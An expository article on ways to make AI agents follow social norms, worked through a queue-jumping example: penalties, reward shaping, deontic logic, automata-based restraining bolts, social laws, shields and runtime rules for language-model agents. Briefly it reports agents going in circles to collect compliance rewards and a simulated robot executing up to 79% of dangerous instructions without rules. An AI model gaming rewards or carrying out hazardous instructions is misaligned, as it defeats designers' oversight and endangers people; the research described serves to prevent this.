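# Encoding social norms in AI agents: explicit rules, delayed penalties and learned behaviour

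## What is a social norm, and where in an AI agent can it be placed?

A social norm is a rule that a group shares about which behaviour is permitted and which is forbidden, and that the group upholds by responding to violations. One example is standing in line at a counter. Usually no law requires it and nothing stops a customer from walking to the front, but most people wait, partly because those who skip the line face glares, complaints or a clerk who refuses to serve them.

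AI agents are programs and robots that choose their own actions to pursue a goal. More and more of them work among people and other agents, where social norms apply, so their designers need a way to get them to follow those norms. A designer can remove the forbidden action, penalize the agent for taking it, reward the agent for behaving well, state the rule in words, or let the agent learn it by watching others. Researchers have tried all of these methods, at first with simple learning programs in game worlds and more recently with agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Comparing the methods requires a definition of a norm, a model of an agent, and an example small enough to work by hand.

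### Norms, walls, goals and habits

Much of this research takes its definition of a social norm from work on law. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models a society with no central enforcer and finds that collective punishment by its members can be enough to deter wrongdoing. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) divides such a system into two parts. A classification scheme labels every action as punishable or not, and an enforcement scheme penalises agents who take the punishable ones. These penalties, or sanctions, need not be severe. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute counts mockery, criticism and exclusion from joint work as sanctions, alongside injury and material loss.

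A norm, unlike a physical limit, can be broken. An agent that bumps into a wall learns about the layout of its surroundings, but not about what its neighbours will tolerate. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can learn unfamiliar norms, is designed to keep the two separate. An agent in its simulated world can make a forbidden move like any other and is sanctioned afterwards.

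Personal goals and convictions also differ from social norms. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes a person who condemns corruption but lives where bribery is widespread and tolerated. The conviction alone is a poor guide to whether this person will bribe an official when the chance comes. A better prediction requires facts about the situation, above all what the person thinks others do and expect.

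A shared habit is not always a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to do it. Conversely, a norm can shape behaviour even when observers hardly ever see anyone follow it. Bicchieri retells an anthropologist's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a favour they would have to repay under the norm of reciprocity.

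Agents that learn separately in the same environment often end up doing the same thing, so it is easy to mistake a habit for a norm in software. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests that work on programs as well as on animals. The first is whether behaviour in the group converges. The second is whether the pattern collapses when the agents can no longer reward and punish one another. A pattern that survives may still count as a norm if the group once upheld it and the members have since internalised it. The third is whether the group can settle on something else when it is run again from a similar start. High-frequency trading firms fail this last test. Each firm's speed hurts the others, so the pressure is social, but every such market moves towards the highest speed that technology allows. By contrast, pricing algorithms in one simulated market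 learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price-cutters with temporary price wars, and they arrived at varying prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

Bicchieri defines social norms without requiring sanctions. For her, a rule is a social norm if enough people know of it and would prefer to follow it, on condition that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to do the same. Some of these people follow the rule because they might be sanctioned, but for others the expectations are enough, so a norm may have no enforcement at all. This definition is probably truer to how people live, but the sanction-based one is easier to use for machines, since an observer can check for sanctions from outside without first settling whether a program has expectations. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room*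 that human sanctions are often nearly silent, such as avoiding the offender or just not replying. The sanction-based definition may therefore also cover some norms that look unenforced to a newcomer.

Wynn and colleagues also stress how many norms there are. Almost every act carries a label, and "you may read what you like" is a norm just as a ban on certain books is. Many of the rules are arbitrary, such as dress codes and greetings. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) calls these "silly rules" and separates them from the important ones. A designer can't derive a silly rule from first principles, because efficiency and harm don't determine, for example, whether the queue at a given counter bends left or right.

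### An agent at a counter

The standard model of an agent is simple. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, describes an agent that interacts step by step with an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, a number called the reward comes back, and the state changes. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Most work also includes a discount factor, written γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The value of a course of action is then

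V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

An agent at the counter with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 can jump the queue and receive 10 points now, or wait and receive 8 points one step later. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points, so a self-interested agent jumps, and the norm has to overcome a gap of 2.8 points. A more patient agent would also jump, because even without discounting, waiting is worth only 8 points.

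So far we have considered only one agent, but a social norm requires others. The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. As Köster and colleagues describe it, the game has a set of states, and each player has its own set of actions. In every state all players act at once, and their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state. Each player receives its own reward, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions. In their version, a player sees only part of the state and bases its policy on that part. With a single player, the game reduces to the ordinary one-agent model, the Markov decision process, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves.

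With several players instead of one, a player's best action depends on the other players' policies. Suppose the customers in line turn a jumper away with probability q, leaving the jumper with nothing. Jumping is then worth 10 × (1 − q), which is less than the 7.2 from waiting once q exceeds 0.28. The selfish choice is therefore to wait in a group that turns away three jumpers in ten and to jump in a group that turns away two in ten, even though the agent, the counter and the points are the same in both.

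Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. In the queue example, a learning agent would sometimes jump the queue and sometimes wait, update its estimate of the reward from each choice, and come to prefer the choice with the higher estimate. After enough tries, the estimates are near 10 for jumping and 7.2 for waiting, and the agent jumps every time. It needs no concept of a queue to learn this. Köster and colleagues consider this an advantage for research because they needn't assume that their agents understand what a rule is; the agents comply just by avoiding what the group punishes. It also means that a norm can influence such an agent only through what it observes, what it can do or what reward it receives. When several agents learn at the same time, each estimates the value of its actions in an environment that the others keep changing.

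A language-model agent gets its actions from a large language model, a network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. A surrounding program describes the situation and the goal in a written prompt, and the model replies with an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), each agent reads its goal and the norms in ordinary language, for example a ban on posting toxic content. An enforcement mechanism around the agents detects, judges and sanctions violations. In the simplest version, any agent can report another, and the reported agent is removed and earns nothing from then on. The points affect a language-model agent less directly than a reinforcement learner, because the 10 and the 8 are only words in its prompt unless someone trains the model further on the rewards.

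### Five places for the same norm

*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) arranges the ways of giving agents moral principles along a line. At one end, a designer writes explicit rules, which are easy to oversee but hard to define for open-ended situations. At the other end, an agent learns everything from behaviour or feedback, which is more adaptable but needs a lot of data and comes without guarantees. The five places for the queue norm run roughly from explicit rules to learning.

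The designer can put the norm into the set of available actions by deleting "jump". The agent can then only "wait", and it collects 7.2. This is a hard constraint, a rule in the agent or its environment that prevents the forbidden action from taking effect. The designer has to specify, for every state, which actions count as jumping. By the definition above, this agent isn't really following a norm, because it cannot jump, but preventing the jump may be all the designer wants.

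A penalty leaves the action possible and attaches a negative reward to it. If the penalty is immediate and certain, anything above 2.8 points is enough. At 3 points, jumping is worth 7 and waiting 7.2. The designer needs a way to recognise violations and must also decide how large the penalty should be. A penalty chosen for the cases the designer had in mind may be too small in others. If the prize for jumping rises from 10 to 15 on a busy day, the agent will jump, because it still gets 12 after the penalty. A penalty can coincide with a sanction, but a designer can also write a penalty into the reward for an act that no other agent would ever punish.

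Reward shaping means adding rewards to a task's own rewards to guide learning. A bonus of 3 points for stepping into line makes waiting worth 3 + 7.2 = 10.2, just more than jumping. Added rewards can generally change the best policy in this way, except in potential-based shaping, where the added reward equals the discounted change in a number that the designer assigns to each state. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so jumping would still be best here. In both cases, the designer has to decide which behaviour earns the extra points, and how many.

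An instruction in words doesn't change the payoffs. If the prompt says "wait your turn", jumping ahead is still worth 10 and waiting 7.2, and the outcome depends on how the model weighs the instruction against its goal. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts this with older multi-agent systems, whose designers wrote obligations, permissions and prohibitions in formal logic and set up monitor programs to fine or exclude violators. A sentence is much easier to write than a formula, but the designer no longer decides what "your turn" covers, which now depends on how the model interprets the phrase.

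The last place to put a norm is the agent's own inference. The designer states no norm and only lets the agent watch others. Suppose a newcomer sees six customers wait and a seventh walk to the front, where the clerk ignores him. To learn the right lesson, the newcomer has to recognise that being ignored was a sanction, connect it with the walk to the front rather than an irrelevant detail such as the man's hat, and change its own plans. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls this ability normative competence. Wynn and colleagues insist that this differs from the previous method, because once somebody states the rule, the task is mere instruction-following. Bicchieri notes a problem with inference in human newcomers. Where a prohibition works, hardly anyone breaks it, so there is little to see, and the absence of queue-jumpers might equally mean that nobody was in a hurry.

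### What counts as working

Compliance alone is a nearly worthless measure, because an agent can avoid jumping the queue by never going near the counter. The measure should also include whether the agent reaches the clerk. Li and colleagues' main score counts an episode as a success only if the agent finishes its whole task without any violations.

Queueing norms also have many exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people about 25 cases of cutting in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and kept the answers of 301 participants who passed an attention check. A customer who has dropped a soup spoon can probably ask for a new one without queueing again. One who wants another soda probably can't, even if serving it would take the clerk no longer than serving a glass of tap water. Participants didn't reject every case, as a flat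 ban would require, and their acceptance came in degrees. A refined rule, that cutting is fine unless you want the main service of the line, also failed to account for their answers. Of the questions asked about each case, the one most closely tied to the verdict was what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in. What people accept may differ from what is right, but an agent that has to get along with people needs to come close to what they accept. Some norms are harder still, because they bind only under certain conditions or only after someone has broken another norm.

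The remaining requirement is that the method should keep working when other agents adapt. The agent with the 3-point penalty waits because 7 is less than 7.2. Suppose an agent without the penalty joins the line and learns to slip in ahead of it every time. The 8 points then arrive after two steps instead of one and are worth 0.81 × 8 = 6.48 today. Jumping still brings 7 after the penalty, so the first agent starts to jump, and everyone behind it has the same reason to jump. An agent that has no jump action would go on waiting and would fall further back with each jumper.

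## Why are ordinary norms hard to write down for a machine?

To stop an agent from jumping a queue, a designer can remove that action, penalise it or reward waiting, but each method requires an exact definition of queue-jumping. Customers can follow "wait your turn" because they already know when the rule applies, who is exempt and what to do after somebody breaks it. A program doesn't know any of this unless the designer writes it down.

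Norms are also hard to formalise because agents can break them, and in most formal specifications breaking a constraint produces a contradiction. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, points out that an agent that breaks a norm is merely in an illegal situation, where further norms may govern what it should do.

### The rules at one counter

Many everyday norms are conditional. For example, "If there is a line, join it at the back" applies only when other people are waiting. Logicians write such a norm as O(α | β), meaning "α is obligatory when β holds", and treat a prohibition as an obligation not to do something.

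A permission is often an exception to a duty. A customer who drops a soup spoon may walk to the front for a new one, although the general rule forbids it. Nobody can violate a permission, so a customer who eats the soup some other way has done nothing wrong.

A duty that must be done once before a deadline is called an achievement obligation. For example, a customer who gets a sandwich can pay at any time before leaving the shop, but must pay by then. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a paper about agents that learn norms, gives the example "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps." A maintenance obligation holds at every moment until the deadline. A customer who has taken a number must stay behind the yellow line until the clerk calls it, and stepping over the line even once before then is a violation.

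A contrary-to-duty obligation, such as "If you pushed in, go to the back," arises only once somebody has broken another norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a library fine, which a reader owes only after returning books late. Such duties are common because people neglect their other duties, and it matters what they do next.

Norms can also conflict. Suppose one norm for waiting in line is to let a frail person in ahead of you, and another is not to let anyone in ahead of the people behind you. When a frail man arrives, a customer in the middle of the line will break one of them.

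### Duties after a violation

Contrary-to-duty obligations have troubled logicians since 1963, when the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man called Jones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets it out in four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
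3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

All four sentences can clearly be true together, but they lead to a contradiction in Standard Deontic Logic, the textbook logic of obligation. Sentences 1 and 2 entail that Jones ought to tell the neighbours he is coming, while 3 and 4 entail that he ought not to. Under one of the logic's axioms, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Dropping that axiom is a poor solution because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one such conflict in this family of logics makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

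Another way out is to give up one of the two inferences. If duties may follow from what people in fact do, as in the step from 3 and 4, somebody who is going to commit a murder acquires a duty to commit it gently, even though he could still refrain. If duties may follow only from other duties, no duty ever follows from sentence 3 for the Jones who stays at home. Keeping track of times helps when the repair comes after the violation, but not when both are present at once. An example is a neighbourhood where there ought to be no dogs, but where there ought to be warning signs if there are dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the puzzle is hard to solve convincingly.

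Norms about what to do once another norm has been broken are hard to specify for an agent. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives two driving rules as an example. A driver should keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind, and should slow down if the car behind is closer than that, so as to leave more space in front. Suppose a designer counts a drive as acceptable only if it breaks no rule. In every acceptable drive the gaps are at least 10 metres, so the slow-down rule never applies, and deleting it leaves the same set of acceptable drives. Once another car is 7 metres behind, every way of continuing is equally unacceptable, so the specification contains no reason to slow down. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that, in general, if a specification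 demands full compliance, such rules, called contrary-to-duty obligations, are superfluous.

The obvious way to relax the requirement is to accept a violation as long as the agent obeys the rule for repairing it. In most cases, this provably makes the original duty superfluous. For example, the car may break the distance rule all day by keeping a 7-metre gap, provided it slows down.

In a small game used to work out both versions, a merchant gathers wood and ore in a forest and carries them to a market. Bandits attack in the dangerous areas. The merchant should stay out of these areas, but if it is in one, it should hand over its goods. Under full compliance, the merchant could never leave home, because leaving meant entering a dangerous area. Under the relaxed version, its best route led through two dangerous areas, although it could have avoided the second.

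### Describing the violation instead of the norm

The merchant's rules were written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It adds a few operators to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic, mainly "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". One version is for finite traces, which are records of sequences that end, such as a visit to a shop. The trace lists, for each step of the visit, which basic statements are true, such as "line" (there is a line) or "jump" (the agent jumps it). A formula is true or false of the whole trace. For example, "always (if line, then not jump)" is true of every visit in which the agent never jumps a line.

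No formula in this logic can mean "it is obligatory that". Neufeld and colleagues proved this in a 2022 paper. Suppose a formula stood for a duty and was true of exactly the visits that comply with it. Its negation would have to mean that there is no such duty. Nobody can violate the absence of a duty, so the negation would be true of every visit, including those that comply with the duty. The formula and its negation would then both be true of the same visit, which is impossible.

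But the logic can describe the events that break a norm. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, write a separate formula of this kind, a violation condition, for each norm and attach a negative reward to it. Below, ◇ means "eventually", ∧ "and", ¬ "not" and U "until". At the counter, their templates give:

| Norm | Formula |
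|---|---|
| If there is a line, don't jump it | ◇(line ∧ jump) |
| Exception: you may go to the front for a spoon | ◇(line ∧ jump ∧ spoon) |
| Once you have your food, pay before you leave | ◇(food ∧ (¬pay U leave)) |
| Once you have a number, stay behind the yellow line until the clerk calls it | ◇(number ∧ (¬called U ¬behind)) |
| If you pushed in and someone objects, step back | ◇(pushed in ∧ objection ∧ ¬step back) |

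The formula for paying is true if the agent gets its food and then doesn't pay before it leaves. The formula for the exception carries a positive reward as large as the penalty for jumping the queue, so when a customer walks up for a spoon, both formulas come true at the same step and the amounts add up to zero.

Separate formulas also make room for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another norm has been broken. An agent that pushes in meets one violation condition if it steps back when someone objects and two if it stays put, so the second norm still matters after the first is broken. When Neufeld and colleagues trained the merchant this way, it handed over its goods in the dangerous area that the set-up forced it to enter, then avoided the next dangerous area.

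Rewarding compliance instead of penalising violations can fail because a conditional rule is satisfied whenever its condition is false. An agent that earns points for following "if there is a line, don't jump it" also earns them in an empty shop. In one set of experiments, such agents went round in circles to keep collecting points.

Separate violation conditions also make conflicts between norms manageable. A single specification that demands two conflicting duties rules out every option. When each duty has its own violation condition, every option still violates something, but the agent can choose the less serious violation if it knows which one that is. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) rank norms strictly, so that a lower norm counts only when choosing among the policies that do best on every higher one. Their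 merchant had to reach the market before sunset, which ranked first, and avoid dangerous areas, which ranked second. It crossed the one dangerous area that blocked its way but avoided another, even though the route through that second area offered more resources.

A strict ranking of norms works badly when there is risk. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage. The paper prefers a looser ranking, in which a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a slight loss on a higher one.

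Some apparent conflicts are hidden exceptions to a norm, but in others a norm is still broken. The customer who fetches a spoon has broken no norm, but the one who lets the frail man in has still made everyone behind wait longer. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) suggests a smaller penalty for breaking the overridden norm, so that the agent has a reason to avoid situations where the two norms conflict.

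### Keeping track of the past

In the standard model of an agent, the reward depends on the current state and action. Suppose two customers are standing at a shop door, each holding a sandwich, and only one has paid. If the state records only where they stand and what they hold, it is the same for both, so a reward based on it can't penalise one for walking out without penalising the other. The same problem arises with an agent at the head of a line, which may have waited there for ten minutes or walked past six people. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for visiting a coffee machine and then an office. When the agent reaches the office, its position doesn't show whether it has been to the coffee machine.

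A full record of what has happened would grow with every step, but an agent usually needs much less memory to follow a norm. Software can translate any formula over finite traces into a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that moves between them according to what is true at each step. The automaton for paying has three states: "nothing owed", "owing" and "broken". Getting food moves it from "nothing owed" to "owing", and paying moves it back. Leaving while it is in "owing" moves it to "broken". If a customer gets a sandwich at step 3 and walks out at step 9 without paying, the automaton is in "owing" from step 3 and reaches "broken" at step 9, when the penalty applies. The ban on jumping needs only two states.

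Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after each violation, because otherwise it would stay in "broken" and would not record a second one. After a violation of a simple conditional duty or a duty to do something before a deadline, it returns to its starting state. For a duty that holds until a deadline, it returns to the state just before the violation. A customer who stands over the yellow line for five time steps therefore commits five violations, and commits no more after moving back.

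The remaining step is to add the automaton's state to the agent's own. The two customers at the door are now in different states, "at the door, nothing owed" and "at the door, owing", and the reward again depends only on the current state and action. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method that the later work adapts. It uses this construction because a best policy for the enlarged problem corresponds to a best policy for the original one, so ordinary learning algorithms work unchanged. The agent must observe the automaton's state, or it couldn't act differently at the door depending on whether it had paid.

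Tracking norms with automata makes the learning problem larger. Each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton, so ten norms with three states each turn every original state into as many as 3¹⁰ = 59,049, though some of these combinations never occur. Neufeld and colleagues note that a long formula can in the worst case produce an enormous automaton, but most norms give manageable ones. The number of norms is therefore the more serious obstacle, since everyday life has a great many.

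### The labelling problem

All of this assumes a labelling function, something that correctly reports at every step whether "line", "jump" and "pay" are true. In a game, the program that runs the world can supply these labels. Neufeld and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that for many real problems, having a labelling function is "a strong assumption", and suggest that another technique, such as detecting objects in images, could provide the labels. A cash register can report "pay" fairly reliably, but "jump" is much harder to detect.

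Queue-jumping can't be defined by positions alone, because an agent can also go from fifth in line to first when the four people ahead give up and go home. The 2022 merchant had a similar problem. Its logic could describe only states, so the rule against cutting down trees became a rule against going from a place with a tree to a place with wood. Neufeld and colleagues noticed that this would also forbid the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring spot where wood already lay. The 2024 version lets formulas mention actions, which solves the problem in a game that has an action called "extract". A robot in a shop probably has no action called "jump", only actions such as "move forward half a metre". Whether that movement counts as queue-jumping depends on who arrived before the robot and whether someone beside the line is waiting or just reading the menu.

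Whether an act breaks a norm can also depend on the person's role. An employee who walks past the line to refill the napkins isn't jumping it, but a customer who walks past it to order lunch is. Legal theorists handle such cases with constitutive norms, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In one of the merchant's rule sets, picking up wood counts as deforestation, and deforestation counts as harming the environment. The designer could extend the ban without rewriting it, by adding that felling a tree also counts as deforestation. This keeps the rules tidy, but someone still has to write every "counts as" rule, and the labels still have to show who is an employee.

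Intentions are even harder to capture in a rule. A customer who wants a spoon and one who wants to order ahead of everybody walk to the front in the same way, so a system watching through a camera can't distinguish them until one of them speaks. If it labels the walk as queue-jumping immediately, it will sometimes flag the wrong person, but if it waits for the order, it can't prevent the jump.

De Giacomo and colleagues show that a rule can depend on facts the agent doesn't observe. In their example, a robot serving drinks and snacks at a party knows where the items and the people are. It must serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. Applying this rule requires each guest's identity, age and record of items received. The robot can learn to follow it without observing these facts, by using the added rewards and the automaton's state. But the system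 that gives the rewards needs the facts, so someone still has to collect them.

Vision models could take over some of this work. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill with 1,853 questions about first-person video clips. For each question, a model had to pick the most appropriate next action and the reason for it. The best model got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Those models date from early 2025, so their outdated scores are less useful here than the breakdown of their errors. Over 70% of the errors came from reasoning about norms and under 25% from misperceiving the scene.

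Small error rates add up, too. If a detector wrongly reports a jump in 1% of steps, an agent that waits its turn for 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false violation. A single error can also persist in an automaton. If the register fails to record a payment, the automaton stays in "owing", and a customer who paid is marked as violating the norm when they walk out. Parac and colleagues deal with unreliable labels by tracking the probability of each automaton state instead of assuming that one is certain. Their agents, which also had to learn the automaton, did about as well as agents with hand-built ones. The method is meant for sensors that sometimes misreport an event, and it can't resolve disagreement among customers about whether asking for another soda counts as jumping the queue.

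## Can an agent be built so that it cannot break the norm?

Once a designer has described a violation exactly, software can penalise it or prevent it. Prevention seems easy with one agent at a counter, since the designer only has to delete the "jump" action. It is harder in a group, because every restriction on one agent changes what the others can count on, and a badly chosen set can leave them all stuck.

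Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied this problem for mobile robots. One setting they considered was a Stanford building with about 100 robots and many programmers. No programmer could work through every possible encounter, and robots that negotiated whenever they met might have to negotiate at every step. Their solution is a social law, a set of restrictions on actions that designers fix in advance and every agent obeys. For example, if all robots keep to the right of a path, no two meet head-on, so they don't need to negotiate.

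### Traffic laws for robots

The robots move one cell at a time on an n-by-n grid. They receive destinations at random times and should reach them quickly, without two robots ever being in the same cell. A ban on all movement would prevent collisions, but no robot would reach its destination.

For robots without sensors, Shoham and Tennenholtz require every robot to keep moving along a single loop that passes through every cell. This rules out collisions, but it leaves the robots nothing to plan and makes travel slow. On a 100-by-100 grid, a robot needs 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

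A better law is possible if robots can see the neighbouring cells. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with rows alternating between right and left, and columns between down and up. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one moving along a column has priority. To reach a cell between the streets, a robot enters the block at a fixed point and follows set rules about where to move and when to wait. On a large grid with few robots for its size, a trip that would take a lone robot n steps takes at most about 3n. The robots still choose their own routes and the order of their errands.

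### How hard is it to find a good law?

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand, but they also asked whether a computer could find them. That requires a definition of a good law. In their model, each restriction pairs an action with a condition under which agents may not take it. At the counter, the action could be "order" and the condition "somebody who arrived earlier is still waiting". Agents may want to move between certain states, such as being outside the shop and being at the counter. A law is useful if an agent in any of these states has a lawful plan that will reach any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do.

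A total ban on ordering isn't useful, because nobody would ever get food. Having no law isn't useful either, because others might push in front of a waiting customer forever. The queueing rule is useful as long as customers leave the counter once they have their food.

Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete in the number of states one agent can be in. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no algorithm can find one quickly in every case unless every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof shows that an algorithm for finding useful laws could also solve a standard logic puzzle, in which switches must be set so that a list of conditions holds. The agent has to pass through one state for each condition. The action "switch 1 on" moves it forward only if the law forbids "switch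 1 off", so any useful law also gives a solution to the puzzle.

The theorem measures the size of the problem by the number of states one agent can be in, not by the number of agents, and all agents in the model are of the same kind. It therefore doesn't imply that adding ten more identical robots makes the search harder. The search becomes harder when each agent's state includes more facts, because every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Twenty such facts give 1,048,576 states. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the search can be done in time polynomial in the number of states if the agent's state splits into separate components, such as position and arm angle, and only a few laws affect each component. The number of states still doubles with each added fact, but designers need to run the search only once, before the robots start.

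Several laws may be useful for the same group. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, propose choosing one that restricts the agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt when their goals or abilities change.

### Preventing the act or punishing it

A social law requiring robots to drive on the right doesn't by itself stop a robot from driving on the left. Research on norms for software agents therefore distinguishes regimentation, which makes forbidden acts impossible, from enforcement, which detects and sanctions them (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026, *Institutional AI*). With regimentation, the designer doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty, because an agent gains nothing from an act it can't perform, however large the reward.

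Electronic institutions applied regimentation to open groups of programs with different owners. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) describes them as setting what agents may and may not do, and under what circumstances. A designer specifies the roles, the stages of an interaction and the messages each role may send at each stage. The software described in *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) can run any institution specified this way.

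In these systems, each agent communicates with the institution through its own governor, a program that keeps a copy of the institution's current state. When the agent sends a message, the governor forwards it only if the rules allow it at that point. In an auction, for example, a bid sent after the close would not reach the auctioneer. A shop that took orders only by message could handle its queue the same way, by forwarding an order only when the clerk has called the sender's number. Customers would then be unable to order early, whatever software they ran.

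The governor can do this because the acts that matter are all messages that pass through it. It doesn't detect a customer buying a better number from someone else outside the shop. Regimentation also still requires detecting violations, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a persistent bottleneck for norms in open systems. It makes detection more urgent, since the software must recognise a forbidden act before it takes effect.

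### How a shield works

Many actions aren't messages with a fixed format, and some are harmful only because of what they lead to. A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes against a formal rule and replaces it if it is unsafe. It also works while the agent is still learning and has to try actions to find out what they do.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with two agents, blue and orange, in a corridor of six cells. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, which in this example is that the agents must never collide. Software turns the rule into an automaton, as it did for the norm about paying. The designer also supplies a rough model of the world, which here tracks only the distance between the agents and how their moves change it.

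The software then combines the rule and the model into a game between the environment and the shield. It computes all the states from which the shield can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. This set leaves out collisions and states where a collision has become unavoidable, such as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time.

At run time, the agents propose their actions together. If the resulting state is in the safe set, the shield lets the actions through. Otherwise it substitutes a safe combination that changes as few agents' actions as possible. Suppose blue is in cell 3 and proposes to stay, while orange is in cell 4 and proposes to move left. The shield makes both stay and gives orange a penalty of 1 point, which helps it learn not to propose the move again. A shield at the counter would replace "jump" with "wait" in the same way.

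In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' tests with two agents on four grid maps, agents trained with a shield never collided. Agents trained by the same algorithm without a shield averaged 0.2 to 0.9 collisions, depending on the map. The shielded agents also reached their targets in fewer steps than the unshielded ones on three of the four maps. The researchers also tried a simpler algorithm with a higher collision penalty instead of a shield. Some collisions remained, and on two maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets.

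### One shield or many

A central shield for the whole group has to account for every combination of the agents' actions. Each agent on these maps can stay or move up, down, left or right. Two agents have 5² = 25 combinations, five have 3,125, and ten have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. Ten agents on a grid of only 25 cells can also be arranged in up to 25¹⁰ ways, about 95 trillion. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't build a central shield for more than two agents on their maps.

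Their alternative is to divide the map into blocks and give each block its own shield, which monitors only the agents inside. To cross a border, an agent asks to leave one shield and join the next, and it stays where it is unless both shields allow the move. Adding "join" and "leave" gives each agent seven possible actions, so a shield that handles up to three agents has 7³ = 343 combinations to consider, however many agents are elsewhere.

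Local shields prevented every collision in two tasks with four agents, over 20,000 training episodes each. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. However, because they had to wait at borders, agents with local shields took slightly longer to reach their targets than agents with a central shield on all four two-agent maps. In the task with the most collisions, unshielded agents earned more reward than shielded ones.

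Dividing the work is safe here because two agents collide only if they are in the same place, so if every block is free of collisions, the whole map is too. Other norms are harder to divide. If a shop may hold at most 20 customers, a shield that monitors only one aisle can't detect whether the shop is full. The designer can give each aisle a quota, but then the system turns people away from a crowded aisle even when the rest of the shop is empty. A queue that runs through several blocks has a similar problem, because the shields would have to share data on who arrived first.

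*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof that one component is safe may rely on guarantees about the others. In a line of people, if each customer's shield guarantees that its owner won't step backwards, the shield of the customer behind only has to prevent steps that are too far forward. The calculation for each customer then stays small even in a long line, but each guarantee holds only if the neighbour is actually running the shield.

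### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent can write any program or message, so computing a set of safe actions in advance is rarely practical. Recent systems instead use ordinary code outside the model to check each action just before it takes effect.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger event, conditions to check and a response. For example, if an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the system asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider. A rule for the counter could be triggered by "order" and stop the agent if the clerk hasn't called its number.

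Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot that received instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

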